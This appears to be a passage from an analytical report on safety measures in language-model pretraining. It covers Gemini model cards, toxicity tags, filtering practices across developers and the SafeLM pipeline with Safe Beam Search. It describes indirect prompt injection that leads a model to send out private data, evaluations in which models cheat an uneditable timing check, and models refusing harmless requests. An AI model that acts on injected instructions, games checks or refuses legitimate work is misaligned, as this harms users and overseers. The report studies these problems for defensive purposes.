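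Two later model cards from Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026), have no section on risks and mitigations. Each model builds on the previous Flash model, so any conditioning that shaped the earlier weights probably still has some influence. But Google has also added newer text, since Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025 and the 3.7 and 3.8 Flash models have information up to March 2026 in some subjects. The cards don't make clear at which stage Google added this text or whether it carried labels.

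Gemini 4 Argon is the newest large model in the family. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page dates its card to 13 October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on model training. The newsletter thezvi, which went through the report at length, summarises the methods in that section as dataset filtering, pre-training monitoring, post-training data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The summary does not mention conditional pretraining.

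The absence of conditional pretraining from the summary is weak evidence that Google has given the method up. The summary closely matches the four items that Google explained in the Gemini 2.5 report, which also left out conditional pretraining even though Google had named it just before. A summary of a few words could also omit a term that is in the original. The newsletter's writer finds Google's whole account of its mitigations vague and attributes the vagueness to trade secrets. Google last listed conditional pretraining directly in this series of documents in November 2025, and its use in Gemini 4 Argon is unconfirmed.

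### Safety scores from one generation to the next

Google publishes safety scores in the same documents, nearly always as a change from an earlier model. The Gemini 2.5 report compares its models with the corresponding Gemini 1.5 models. In the table, a minus sign in the first three rows means fewer violations of Google's policies, and a plus sign in the last row means a more helpful model.

| Automated test | 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro against 1.5 Pro |
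|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, answers about images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

The two Flash models can be compared directly because they share a baseline. On English text, 2.5 Flash lost about a third of the reduction in violations that 2.0 Flash had achieved, but it also became far more helpful. Google explains that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, so it trained the 2.5 models to refuse less, which can affect the automated safety scores. The rise in violations therefore doesn't by itself show that Google's pretraining got worse.

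The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Google's second test, Gemini models attacked the target model with natural-language requests, other Gemini models judged the answers, and the attackers used the judgements to improve. The share of results that violated the policy on dangerous content fell from 43.5% for 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for 2.5 Pro, although the Pro model barely changed on the standard English test. Among the Flash models, it fell from 38.3% for version 1.5 to 25.2% for 2.0, then rose slightly to 26.9% for 2.5.

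For the Gemini 3 series, Google DeepMind gives the changes in percentage points. In all three columns of scores below, lower is better.

| Model | Conditional pretraining | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, several languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | listed | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro | by link | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash | by link | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
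| 3.6 Flash | by link | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | no mitigation list | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | no mitigation list | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

The largest improvement, 10.4 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, appears beside the card that lists conditional pretraining, but Google had already named that method for Gemini 2.5. If both models used it, its introduction cannot explain the improvement. Changes in how Google applied it could explain at most part of the improvement, and Google describes no such changes.

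Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 1.5 does not isolate the effect of conditional pretraining either. The Gemini 2.5 report does not make clear whether the 1.5 models had it, and much else changed. Google improved its data filtering and removal of duplicates, altered the architecture, used more computing power for reinforcement learning and trained the models to reason at length before answering. It also trained its smaller models partly to imitate a larger model's predictions, so some of a Flash model's behavior could come from the larger model.

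Because so many things changed at once, the overall result does not show how much each change contributed. If violations fell by ten points between two generations, better filtering might account for four of them, fine-tuning for five and labels for one. Or filtering and fine-tuning might have cut violations by twelve points while the labels added two. Both accounts fit the published figure, and only a matched comparison with and without the labels could distinguish them.

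Scores also vary considerably between closely related models. Violations in the multilingual test fell by 5.45 points from 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and rose by 5.4 points from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, although each model builds on the one before. Google does not explain either change in the cards. The rows cannot be added together to get a long-term trend, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that scores in one card are not directly comparable with those in earlier ones. thezvi also complains that Google switches between comparing Gemini 4 Argon with 3.8 Flash and with 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always comes out ahead.

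The automated scores contain errors. Google's reviewers read the flagged answers for the 2.5 models and found that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. The remaining cases were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful writing that users had explicitly asked for, often in fiction. A toxicity label would be expected to help control hateful writing, but Google does not break these results down by training method.

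In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or e-mail that the model will read, for example to make it send out private data. Google added training against such attacks in Gemini 2.5 and credits it for the models' greater resistance. In one test, which builds the attack from random tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This still compares different generations of models, but Google's explanation is plausible because the training and the test address the same narrow threat. Google makes no comparable claim for conditional pretraining.

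### Which training stage matters

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, tried to find out which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties. The team published the result as an informal research update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning).

The Google DeepMind team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through pretraining only. They fine-tuned these on Gemini's usual mixture of example answers and stopped there, leaving out reinforcement learning and any other later stage. Then they compared the results with the production versions on four groups of tests:

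- *Dilemmas.* The models faced single prompts that posed an alignment dilemma. An automated rater recorded how often they made the wrong decision and how often they seemed aware of being in a test.
- *Harmful and harmless requests.* The team measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and how often they refused harmless prompts that only looked harmful.
- *Cheating.* The models had to make a program run faster, with a timing script they were not allowed to edit. A rater counted the attempts in which they cheated in some way.
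- *Real use.* Automated raters looked for unwanted behaviour in the models' reasoning and answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of a free Google service. The team warns that many of the cases they flagged are probably false alarms.

The fine-tuned models and the production models had very similar scores throughout. Contrary to their expectations, the team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution against extending the finding to other companies' models and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

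This is a real comparison of training stages, which the scores between generations are not. But both sides of it share the same pretraining. If S is a model's score on one of the tests, the team found that

S(pretraining + fine-tuning) ≈ S(pretraining + fine-tuning + later stages).

The effect of a label in pretraining would be a different quantity,

S(pretraining with labels + fine-tuning) − S(pretraining without labels + fine-tuning),

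and the second term requires a model that the team did not train. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card links to a list that includes conditional pretraining, so the method was probably present on both sides of the 3.1 Pro comparison, where its effect would cancel out.

If both versions of a model gave unsafe answers to 3% of harmful prompts, the experiment would not show whether labels in pretraining had lowered the fine-tuned model's rate. Without the labels, that model might also have scored 3%, which would make them useless for this purpose, or 6%, which would mean they had halved the rate. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of filtering, because Google applies both before fine-tuning begins.

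The experiment also doesn't show how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed, although the title attributes the result to fine-tuning. The Gemini 2.5 report gives that reading some support, since Google's fine-tuning examples include revised answers to harmful requests and so teach the tested behaviour directly. The team now regards supervised fine-tuning as a good stage at which to intervene and plans to do so. In these two models, reinforcement learning seems to have changed the measured safety properties very little, which weakens one objection to pretraining measures, that reinforcement learning would overwrite their effects. Fine-tuning could still have overwritten the effect of any labels before reinforcement learning began.

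## Whether other developers report using tags

Developers' reports on Gemma 4, Beam and the main Nemotron 3 models, published between December 2025 and November 2026, describe filtering the pretraining data but don't mention toxicity tags. Two surveys of older models also mostly describe filtering, with PaLM 2 as the only clear exception. Li and colleagues call filtering out toxic text a common practice. But developers publish only part of what they do, and Google's documents on Gemini show that a technique can easily go unmentioned.

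### Scores that the model never sees

Many developers attach a quality or toxicity score to every document, which can look like tagging. Usually, though, the score only decides which documents the model reads and how often. If document xᵢ has the score sᵢ, training then minimises

Σ w(sᵢ) · [−log p(xᵢ)],

where w is the average number of times the document appears. A weight of 0 removes it and a weight of 2 shows it twice. A tag, by contrast, becomes part of what the model reads. Suppose a forum thread scores 0.8 for toxicity. A developer might halve its weight, but whenever the thread does appear, its text is the same as before. Nobody can later ask this model for harmless text by putting a low score in the prompt, because the model never saw the scores. A developer can also use one score for both purposes.

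At NVIDIA, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, used toxicity scores only to select training data. They couldn't use Perspective API on billions of documents because of its rate limits, so they trained their own classifier on 320,000 labelled examples. On 50,000 web documents, its scores correlated at 0.8 with Perspective's. They ran it on more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so they had already done the part of tagging that takes the most compute.

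They then grouped web text by toxicity, set how often to sample each group and trained a model with two billion parameters. Its average benchmark score was 53.6 or 55.0, depending on how they formed the groups, compared with 56.8 when they ignored toxicity. Grouping by quality instead raised the score to as much as 57.9. Grouping by toxicity probably did worse partly because the classifier flagged many articles on sensitive subjects such as war and protests, which were often well written. Toxicity scores were more useful when combined with quality. In a separate test, selecting text that resembled clean, high-quality documents raised the average from 54.9 to 55.6.

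Tagging would have let the team keep such articles at full weight. All four inventors of MEDA and INST were among the paper's authors, but the team did not include tags in the methods it compared, and the paper does not cite the 2023 paper. The team removed Reddit conversations with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

### Gemma 4 and Beam

Gemma is Google's family of smaller models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes the filtering of pretraining data in one sentence, which says that the team filters out benchmark questions and tries to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and of the model reciting its training text. A later passage on safety adds that the team removed certain personal information and other sensitive data. Neither passage mentions conditional pretraining, which Google lists for Gemini. The report does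 mention control tokens, but these mark the format of a conversation, such as the end of a turn.

Google DeepMind does not explain this difference between its two families. The account may be too short to cover everything, or Google may consider tags unsuitable for a model with public weights, since anyone could then set the harmful label. Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini, so its public vocabulary might contain traces of any tags that are special tokens, but not of tags written in plain English.

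Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, is much larger, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection's safety filters covered sexual material and sensitive personal data, among other things. The company plans to add detectors for individual kinds of harm, but only as part of filtering.

Reflection also used scores to select training data. It attached quality signals and classifier scores to 97 billion web documents, sorted the English text into 20 quality tiers, kept the top nine, and trained on the best text about twice. One small test set included well-written documents on taboo subjects, to check that the quality classifier did not reject them because of their topic. Reflection does not describe adding any of these scores to the text, so a document on a taboo subject that passed the filters would have gone into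 training unlabelled.

In Reflection's own conversational tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection reached these figures with filtering followed by extensive safety training after pretraining. It reports no comparison with a tagged model, so the figures do not show whether tags would have helped.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

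Among companies other than Google, NVIDIA is an obvious candidate to use toxicity tags in its products, because Prabhumoye and colleagues developed INST there. The filters described in its reports on Nemotron, its main family of language models, are mostly about quality. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes filters that remove low-quality documents, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a similar process for web text.

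The next generation followed the same approach. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports sorting web pages into quality groups and training only on the medium group and above. For the much larger model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), quality-filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second. NVIDIA does not mention MEDA or INST when describing the new pretraining data for either model.

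A quality filter still removes some toxic text. Parmar and colleagues found that pages from adult sites and online communities were mostly low quality and had the highest share of toxic content. NVIDIA could therefore discard much of the worst material without scoring it for toxicity.

NVIDIA also added multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios to Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data, with reasoning written by another company's model. This gives Nemotron more text about good conduct but leaves any harmful text in the data untagged.

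The newest report, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a label that is stored with a document but is not part of its text. A language model translated English documents into 12 Indian languages and graded each translation from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75 and had the model rewrite and recheck the rest. It kept the grades of the accepted translations in the records "for traceability", but does not describe showing them to the model being trained.

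These reports mainly describe the data NVIDIA has added since the previous model, so a tag in an older dataset could remain in use without appearing in a new report. NVIDIA's researchers also continue to study labels that the model reads, as Cui and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments with quality grades, but this research doesn't show that the Nemotron models use such labels.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Chinese developers

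Two surveys from early 2025 compare the technical reports of many other developers, for models released up to 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) has a table of 17 models and datasets from companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and NVIDIA. Only PaLM 2 is marked as annotating toxic content. The survey reports that Google added control tokens, based on signals from Perspective API, to part of PaLM 2's pretraining data.

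The Chinese developers in the same survey removed harmful text. Yi's developers used a classifier to remove violence, pornography and political propaganda. InternLM2's developers combined a list of 13 million unsafe domains with classifiers for toxic comments and pornography. DeepSeek also filtered the data for DeepSeek-V2 but did not publish its exact criteria.

However, the survey's table does not fully match its text. One passage cites the documents on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and PaLM 2 as examples of annotating toxic content, but the table does not mark GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 as doing so. The citations for those two models are a reason to look further, but without a description of what OpenAI or Google did, they are not evidence of tagging.

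In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight ways of selecting or filtering text, none of which is tagging. They list Alibaba's Qwen among the models whose developers used a toxicity classifier. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 or Mistral's Mixtral. Their survey could easily have missed tags, though, because they were looking for filters and their table does not include PaLM 2.

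The two surveys also disagree on what some developers did. The first says OpenAI used a word list and classifiers to remove erotic content from GPT-4's data, but Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4 as having no documented strategy. Stranisci and Hardmeier also write that Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it, and used the information later. The first survey lists Llama 3 among the models with blocklists of harmful sites and words. The two accounts of Llama 3 could both be true if they describe different steps, but neither mentions labels in the text the model was trained on.

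Neither survey can establish what these companies do in 2026, because their models have changed several times since then. IBM's models are not in either table.

### Open projects

The open-data group LAION tried tagging in public. In May 2023, Rallio proposed starting every training document with descriptive tags and a short synopsis, much as fan-fiction sites label their stories. The tags could cover any kind of content, not just toxicity. Rallio argued mainly that tagging is more transparent, because users and auditors can read the tags, whereas companies don't publish the instructions and scoring programs that shape their chatbots.

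The project produced three experimental language models and a labelling model that reads about 2,000 words and writes the tags. Despite the name "conditional pretraining", the team made all three language models by further training existing base models on tagged text. The models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were each trained on about two million examples of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The model with 20 billion parameters was trained on about 600,000 examples. By comparison, the smallest training runs in NVIDIA's 2023 experiments used 192 billion tokens, with labels from the start.

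Rallio demonstrated the tags by making a model act as either a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot, but gave no toxicity measurements and no comparison with an untagged model. The team was still converting large pretraining collections at the time, so the note describes a prototype that was not pretrained on tagged text from the beginning.

The note also attributes the paper by Korbak and colleagues to Anthropic, though most of them worked elsewhere. That attribution is not evidence that Anthropic trains Claude with tags.

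*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a later open project, deals with public-domain text. Because this text is scarce, the team wanted to keep most of it rather than discard everything toxic. They released an annotated dataset, a toxicity classifier and prompts for generating synthetic text from toxic sources. Other developers could use the annotations to select training data or turn them into tags.

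The table combines these cases with those from Google and with SafeLM, the research model by Maini and colleagues. "None reported" applies only to the documents discussed here.

| Model | Status | Reported treatment of pretraining text | Tags the model can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (2023) | production | some filtering, some toxicity labels | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro (2025) | production | filtering and conditional pretraining | probably, but content of labels undisclosed |
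| Gemma 4 (2026) | open release | filtering | none reported |
| Beam (2026) | open release | removal or redaction | none reported |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Ultra (2025–26) | open release | quality filtering | none reported |
| GPT-4o (2024) | production | filtering | unclear, survey inconsistent |
| Llama 3 (2024) | open release | accounts differ | none reported |
| Qwen, Yi, InternLM2 (2023–24) | open or production | filtering with classifiers | none reported |
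| Claude, Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 (2023–24) | open or production | no strategy found by survey | none reported |
| LAION models (2023) | prototype | content tags in further training | yes |
| SafeLM (2025) | research release | several measures, including a harm tag | yes |

### What disclosure forms ask

Companies also answer outsiders' questions about their training data. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Stanford CRFM, includes three questions on data processing, defined as any method that substantively changes the content of the data. Inserting a tag would seem to fit this definition. Google received a point for explaining the purpose of its methods, but none for listing them or for explaining how it carries them out.

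Google mentioned conditional pretraining in its answer to only one of these questions. When asked for its methods, it named deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, and the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete. When asked for the purpose, it listed safety measures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including conditional pretraining. When asked about techniques, it repeated the three methods from its first answer. The answers therefore confirm that conditional pretraining has a safety purpose but add no detail about it. Google's scores alone also don't show whether it is more secretive than its competitors.

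The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. The form for this summary has three fields on data processing: one on respecting copyright holders' opt-outs, one on removing illegal content, and an optional one for anything else. None of them requires developers to report labelling, so a developer who tagged every document could complete the form without mentioning the tags.

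Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes filtering and leaves the optional field empty. But Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists conditional pretraining. Anyone relying on the EU summary would wrongly conclude that Google had only filtered the data. Readers could make the same mistake about any model with "none reported" in the table.

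A direct question can lead a developer to disclose more. The EU form includes a question about whether the developer trained on data from its users, and Google answers that it uses data such as chats with its Gemini apps. Google had declined to give Stanford CRFM this kind of source, saying that detailed information about training data could help attackers. The same concern could apply to tags, since someone who knew the label for harmful text could try putting it in a prompt.

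When a developer doesn't mention tags, that is stronger evidence that it didn't use them if outsiders can check. NVIDIA has released most of the new pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Nano, so researchers can search that text for labels, although they would miss any that NVIDIA added just before training. With Gemma and Beam, researchers can test whether putting likely labels in front of a prompt changes the output. Neither check is possible for Claude and GPT-4o, because their weights and training data are private.

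## How the SafeLM pretraining pipeline is built

Maini and colleagues published their labelling method in detail in April 2025, whereas Google names its method without describing it. They included the scoring rubric, the rewriting prompts and the search algorithm for SafeLM. Their NeurIPS 2025 version groups the work into four steps: filtering, rewriting, refusal training and tagging.

The web pages come from FineWeb, a large public collection, and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Simple filters had already removed some of the toxic text from FineWeb, so the pipeline mostly deals with what those filters missed. The rest of the training mix is programming questions, mathematics pages and synthetic textbooks. The model uses the design and training settings of SmolLM2, a small open model.

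### Scores from 0 to 5

Every page first gets a harm score. The rubric has six levels, and the score decides which of three treatments the page gets.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing inappropriate, suitable for children | kept as it is |
| 1 | mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | rewritten |
| 2 | minor personal insults, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | rewritten |
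| 3 | stereotypes about social groups, moderate violence, non-graphic sexual content | rewritten |
| 4 | slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could lead to harm | turned into a refusal |
| 5 | threats, hate speech, instructions for illegal acts, people's private data | turned into a refusal |

A page's score is the highest that any of its content warrants, not the sum. The rubric's worked example is a sentence proposing to overthrow a corrupt government, which scores 4. The scale covers much more than the rudeness that Perspective API measures, so even a friendly page of stock tips could score 2.

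GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the rubric to a sample of FineWeb and gave a short reason for each score. These scores served as the reference for building and testing faster classifiers. The paper's figures for this step are inconsistent. Its abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and a later passage calls them "expert-annotated". The appendix lists 39,000 training examples: 30,000 from FineWeb and 3,000 each from 4chan, ToxiGen (a collection of machine-written hate speech) and a set of comments published by Jigsaw. The larger figure fits the published data better. The *safety_data* dataset from Locus Lab, the Carnegie Mellon group that hosts the project's files, has one file for each of these four sources and between 10,000 and 100,000 rows.

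### Why the higher score counts

Scoring the whole collection with GPT-4o-mini would have been too expensive, so the team used two cheaper classifiers. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model from Alibaba, which takes the rubric and a page as input and outputs a score. The other is gte-base, a small model (137 million parameters) that converts text into a list of numbers. The team trained it to predict the score from those numbers. It processes 512 tokens at a time, so a longer page is split into pieces and gets the score of its worst piece.

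Several other models flagged too much harmless text to be suitable for scoring. Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because of a supposed "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Qwen model flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens as containing illegal activity.

When the two chosen classifiers disagree, the pipeline keeps the higher score. The following table shows how many harmful pages each method caught in a test set of about 3,000 pages, taking GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct.

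| Method | Caught, of pages scoring 1 or more | Caught, of pages scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 95% | 75% |

The two classifiers work better together than either does alone because they miss different pages. Qwen detects slight problems well but often underrates serious harm, which gte-base rates more accurately. The team accepted false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful pages, since a missed page enters the "safe" data word for word, while a harmless page scored too high usually just gets an unnecessary rewrite.

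There are many such false alarms. GPT-4o-mini gave 2,548 of the test pages a score of 0, and Maini and colleagues' error charts show that Qwen gave 621 of them (24%) a higher score. The combined method keeps the higher of the two scores, so it flags at least those 621 pages. Only 453 test pages received a score above 0 from GPT-4o-mini, so more than half of the pages flagged by the combined method were harmless by the team's own standard.

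The problem also affects the highest scores. On its own, gte-base gave 107 test pages a 4 or 5, while GPT-4o-mini gave only 50 of those pages such a score. The team's chart for the combined method cannot be right. It shows 71 harmless pages scoring 4 or 5, but the combined method takes the higher of the two classifiers' scores, and their separate charts show only 29 such errors in total.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

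LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3. Although the model was too cautious to score pages, the team considered it the best compromise between speed and quality for rewriting. The resulting recontextualised data is called SafeWeb.

The team tried several versions of the instructions. In an early version, they asked the model for a summary that avoided explicit details, and it left out too much. When they asked for a disclaimer at the start, the model wrote wordy text that still omitted key points. They got the best results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students. The team then wrote variants in other formats, including a podcast, a textbook chapter, a TED talk, a children's video and a conversation between friends. A program picks one at random for each page.

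Most of these prompts require the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when quoted alone. The last rule explains much of SafeWeb's style, since a sentence that must be safe on its own has to include its own warning. Nearly all the prompts also specify middle-school students as the audience, so a web page written for adults becomes a text for children of about 11 to 14.

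SafeWeb has 100 billion tokens according to the abstract, but another passage of the paper describes a synthetic dataset of 300 billion. If 100 billion is correct, SafeWeb is a sixth the size of the 600 billion tokens used to train the model. The paper also mentions 12 prompts but prints seven.

The team considered pages with scores of 4 and 5 too harmful to rewrite in this way. They had a language model turn each one into a short dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant declines. The assistant must say clearly that it cannot help and why, without judging the user, and should offer an alternative where there is one. These dialogues form RefuseWeb. To add variety, a program replaces "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

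To create the Moral Education data, LLaMA 3.1-8B turns the refusal dialogues into short third-person articles with headings, like pages on an educational website. These articles are meant to teach the reasoning behind a refusal outside a chat. The paper gives no size for either RefuseWeb or the Moral Education data.

In an invented example, a forum post that scores 5 explains how to phone pensioners, pretend to be their bank and obtain their card numbers. In RefuseWeb, a user asks for a script for such a call, and the assistant declines, explains what the victims lose and offers to describe the warning signs of a fraudulent call. In the Moral Education data, this becomes an article about trust and why people should not impersonate a bank, with little left of the forum post except its subject.

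Developers normally add refusal data in post-training, but SafeLM's pretraining data mixes it with ordinary web text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the SafeLM researchers, describes the original method as applying every safety measure from the first token. Maini and colleagues compare their approach to a child's upbringing, which starts in a protected setting and moves on to difficult subjects later, but SafeLM's training did not follow that order.

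### The data safety report card

Maini and colleagues also propose a use for the harm scores outside the pipeline. Anyone who publishes a training dataset, they suggest, should attach a *data safety report card* with two charts. The first shows the share of a sample that received each harm score from 0 to 5. The second shows how often certain phrases occur per million tokens in 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy, hate and elections. A search tool for very large text collections counts the phrases.

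The first chart is only as reliable as the classifiers used to make it. The second is easy to reproduce, but many of the phrases it counts are poor signs of harm. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", "give up" and "do it yourself", so a helpline's website and a guide to fitting shelves would both raise the count. The team found that SafeWeb contains fewer of the listed phrases than the original pages. They add that the number should not be zero, because a text that explains a harm has to mention it. A low count therefore shows that a dataset seldom uses these phrases, but not necessarily that it is safe.

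### A tag scattered through the text

The tag is a special token that reads "potentially unsafe content". A program goes through a harmful text word by word and, before every word except the first, inserts the tag with a probability of 5%. A text of 1,000 words gets about 50 tags at random positions. The team settled on 5% after also trying 3% and 10%. With *unsafe* standing for the tag, a sentence from the invented forum post might look like this:

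- Say you are calling from the bank, sound worried, and ask her to *unsafe* read out the number on the card.

The pipeline never tags text that it classifies as safe. Because its classifiers flag pages so readily, however, some text that most people would consider harmless may well be tagged. The paper describes the tagged text only as segments "identified as unsafe" and gives no minimum score. The name of one model that Locus Lab uploaded in April 2025 contains "metadata45_10p", which suggests that this model's tags marked text scoring 4 or 5, at a rate of 10%.

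NVIDIA's labels stand in front of the text, and the operator puts the harmless one in front of each prompt. SafeLM has no harmless label, and nobody adds anything to the prompt. The model learns to predict the tag in the same way as any other token, with no change to the training formula. Since the tag occurs only in harmful text, its probability works as a running estimate of harm. For a model that had learned the training data perfectly, the probability of a tag before the next word would be

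p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far).

If there were an 80% chance that the passage was harmful, given the text so far, the tag would have a probability of 4%. Even for text that is certainly harmful, the probability would be only 5%, so it is useful for comparing texts rather than as an absolute number.

Because the tags are scattered, a harmful passage of 100 words has only about a 0.6% chance of containing none (0.95 to the power of 99). A perfect learner would therefore treat a long text without tags as almost certainly harmless. Users' text contains no tags, so the tag's probability would fall in long conversations, whatever their subject. A comparison between possible next words would be affected less, because they all follow the same untagged text.

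Post-training could also erase the link the model had learned between the tag and harmful text. To prevent this, the team included some tagged harmful answers in the data they used to turn the models pretrained with the tag into assistants.

### Safe Beam Search

The tag affects the model's output through a search procedure called Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam. It modifies *beam search*, an old method of generating text that keeps several unfinished continuations, the beams, and extends them in parallel. With k beams, each step goes as follows:

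1. Take the N most probable next tokens for every beam and attach each of them to it, which gives k × N candidates.
2. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens generated so far in each candidate. This is the candidate's likelihood score.
3. Run the model once more on each candidate and read off the probability that the very next token is the tag. This is the one-token lookahead.
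4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Of the remaining half, keep the k candidates with the best likelihood scores.

The procedure returns the most likely of the surviving texts. It involves no chance, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

Suppose the prompt is "To get into a locked car," and the procedure keeps one beam and considers four next words. The probabilities in this table are invented.

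| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| smash | 0.40 | 0.040 | discarded |
| slide | 0.25 | 0.030 | discarded |
| call | 0.20 | 0.002 | chosen |
| ask | 0.15 | 0.001 | passes the filter, less likely |

Ordinary beam search would choose "smash", the most probable word. SafeBeam first removes "smash" and "slide", which have the highest tag probabilities. It then chooses "call" over "ask" because "call" is more probable. "Ask" has the lower tag probability, but SafeBeam ignores tag probabilities after the filter. With two beams, it would keep both words, extend each with four possible next words and choose two of the eight candidates.

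SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates. If someone asks for a soup recipe and all four candidates have tag probabilities close to zero, it still discards two, and one of those may be the best word. If the prompt is so hostile that all four have tag probabilities between 0.045 and 0.05, it still keeps two. SafeBeam therefore steers the model towards less harmful continuations but cannot guarantee a harmless one. A fixed limit on the tag probability could stop the answer altogether when every candidate exceeds it, but the developer would have to find a suitable limit among very small numbers.

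As a second safeguard, Sam and colleagues describe ending the answer when the model produces the tag itself. The operator can then show the user a standard refusal.

The lookahead takes noticeably more computation than ordinary beam search, although Maini and colleagues call it lightweight. With four beams and ten candidate tokens each, the model evaluates 40 candidates at every step instead of four. The protection also depends on the operator running the procedure, so a person who downloads a tagged model and samples from it in the usual way gets no steering from the tag. Similarly, NVIDIA's models were hardly less toxic without their label.

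### What the team released

On the project's website, Maini and colleagues describe the code, data and weights as open source. In October 2025 the site offered the classifier, RefuseWeb, the Moral Education data and the tests for base models. It still listed the two finished models, the report cards and the training code as coming soon, although Locus Lab had been uploading trained models to Hugging Face since April. SafeWeb is also available on Hugging Face. The published classifier uses gte-large instead of the smaller gte-base used in the pipeline, and it doesn't include the second rating from Qwen, so it will not exactly reproduce the scores behind SafeLM.

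Both finished models are now on Hugging Face, but they were probably trained without the tag. The description of the base model, Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, covers scoring, rewriting and refusal training but does not mention tags. Its full file name lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education. The same is true of the assistant version, Locus Lab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. The tagged models appear separately in the list from April 2025, under names that include "metadata" and the tagging rate. SafeBeam needs one of these models, since a model trained without the tag cannot predict it.

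A university team built a complete tagging pipeline for SafeLM, but it is not an example of tags in production. None of the hosting services listed on Hugging Face runs either model, and the models' pages show 14 and 32 downloads in a month. The models are also too weak for most commercial purposes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the version with rewriting, refusals and moral education scored 28.8%, while guessing would score 25%. Beam, the open model from Reflection, has about 300 times as many parameters and was trained on about 40 times as many tokens. Sam and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most production systems still rely on safety training after pretraining.

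## What the SafeLM experiments and their successors found

Maini and colleagues tested their pipeline by training several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, all with SmolLM2's settings, on web text treated in different ways. They report in the abstract of their NeurIPS paper that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. More than half of that drop came from changes to the training text, before the team added the tag. The rest came from the tag and Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam), and the published figures don't separate their effects.

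### Attack success at three stages

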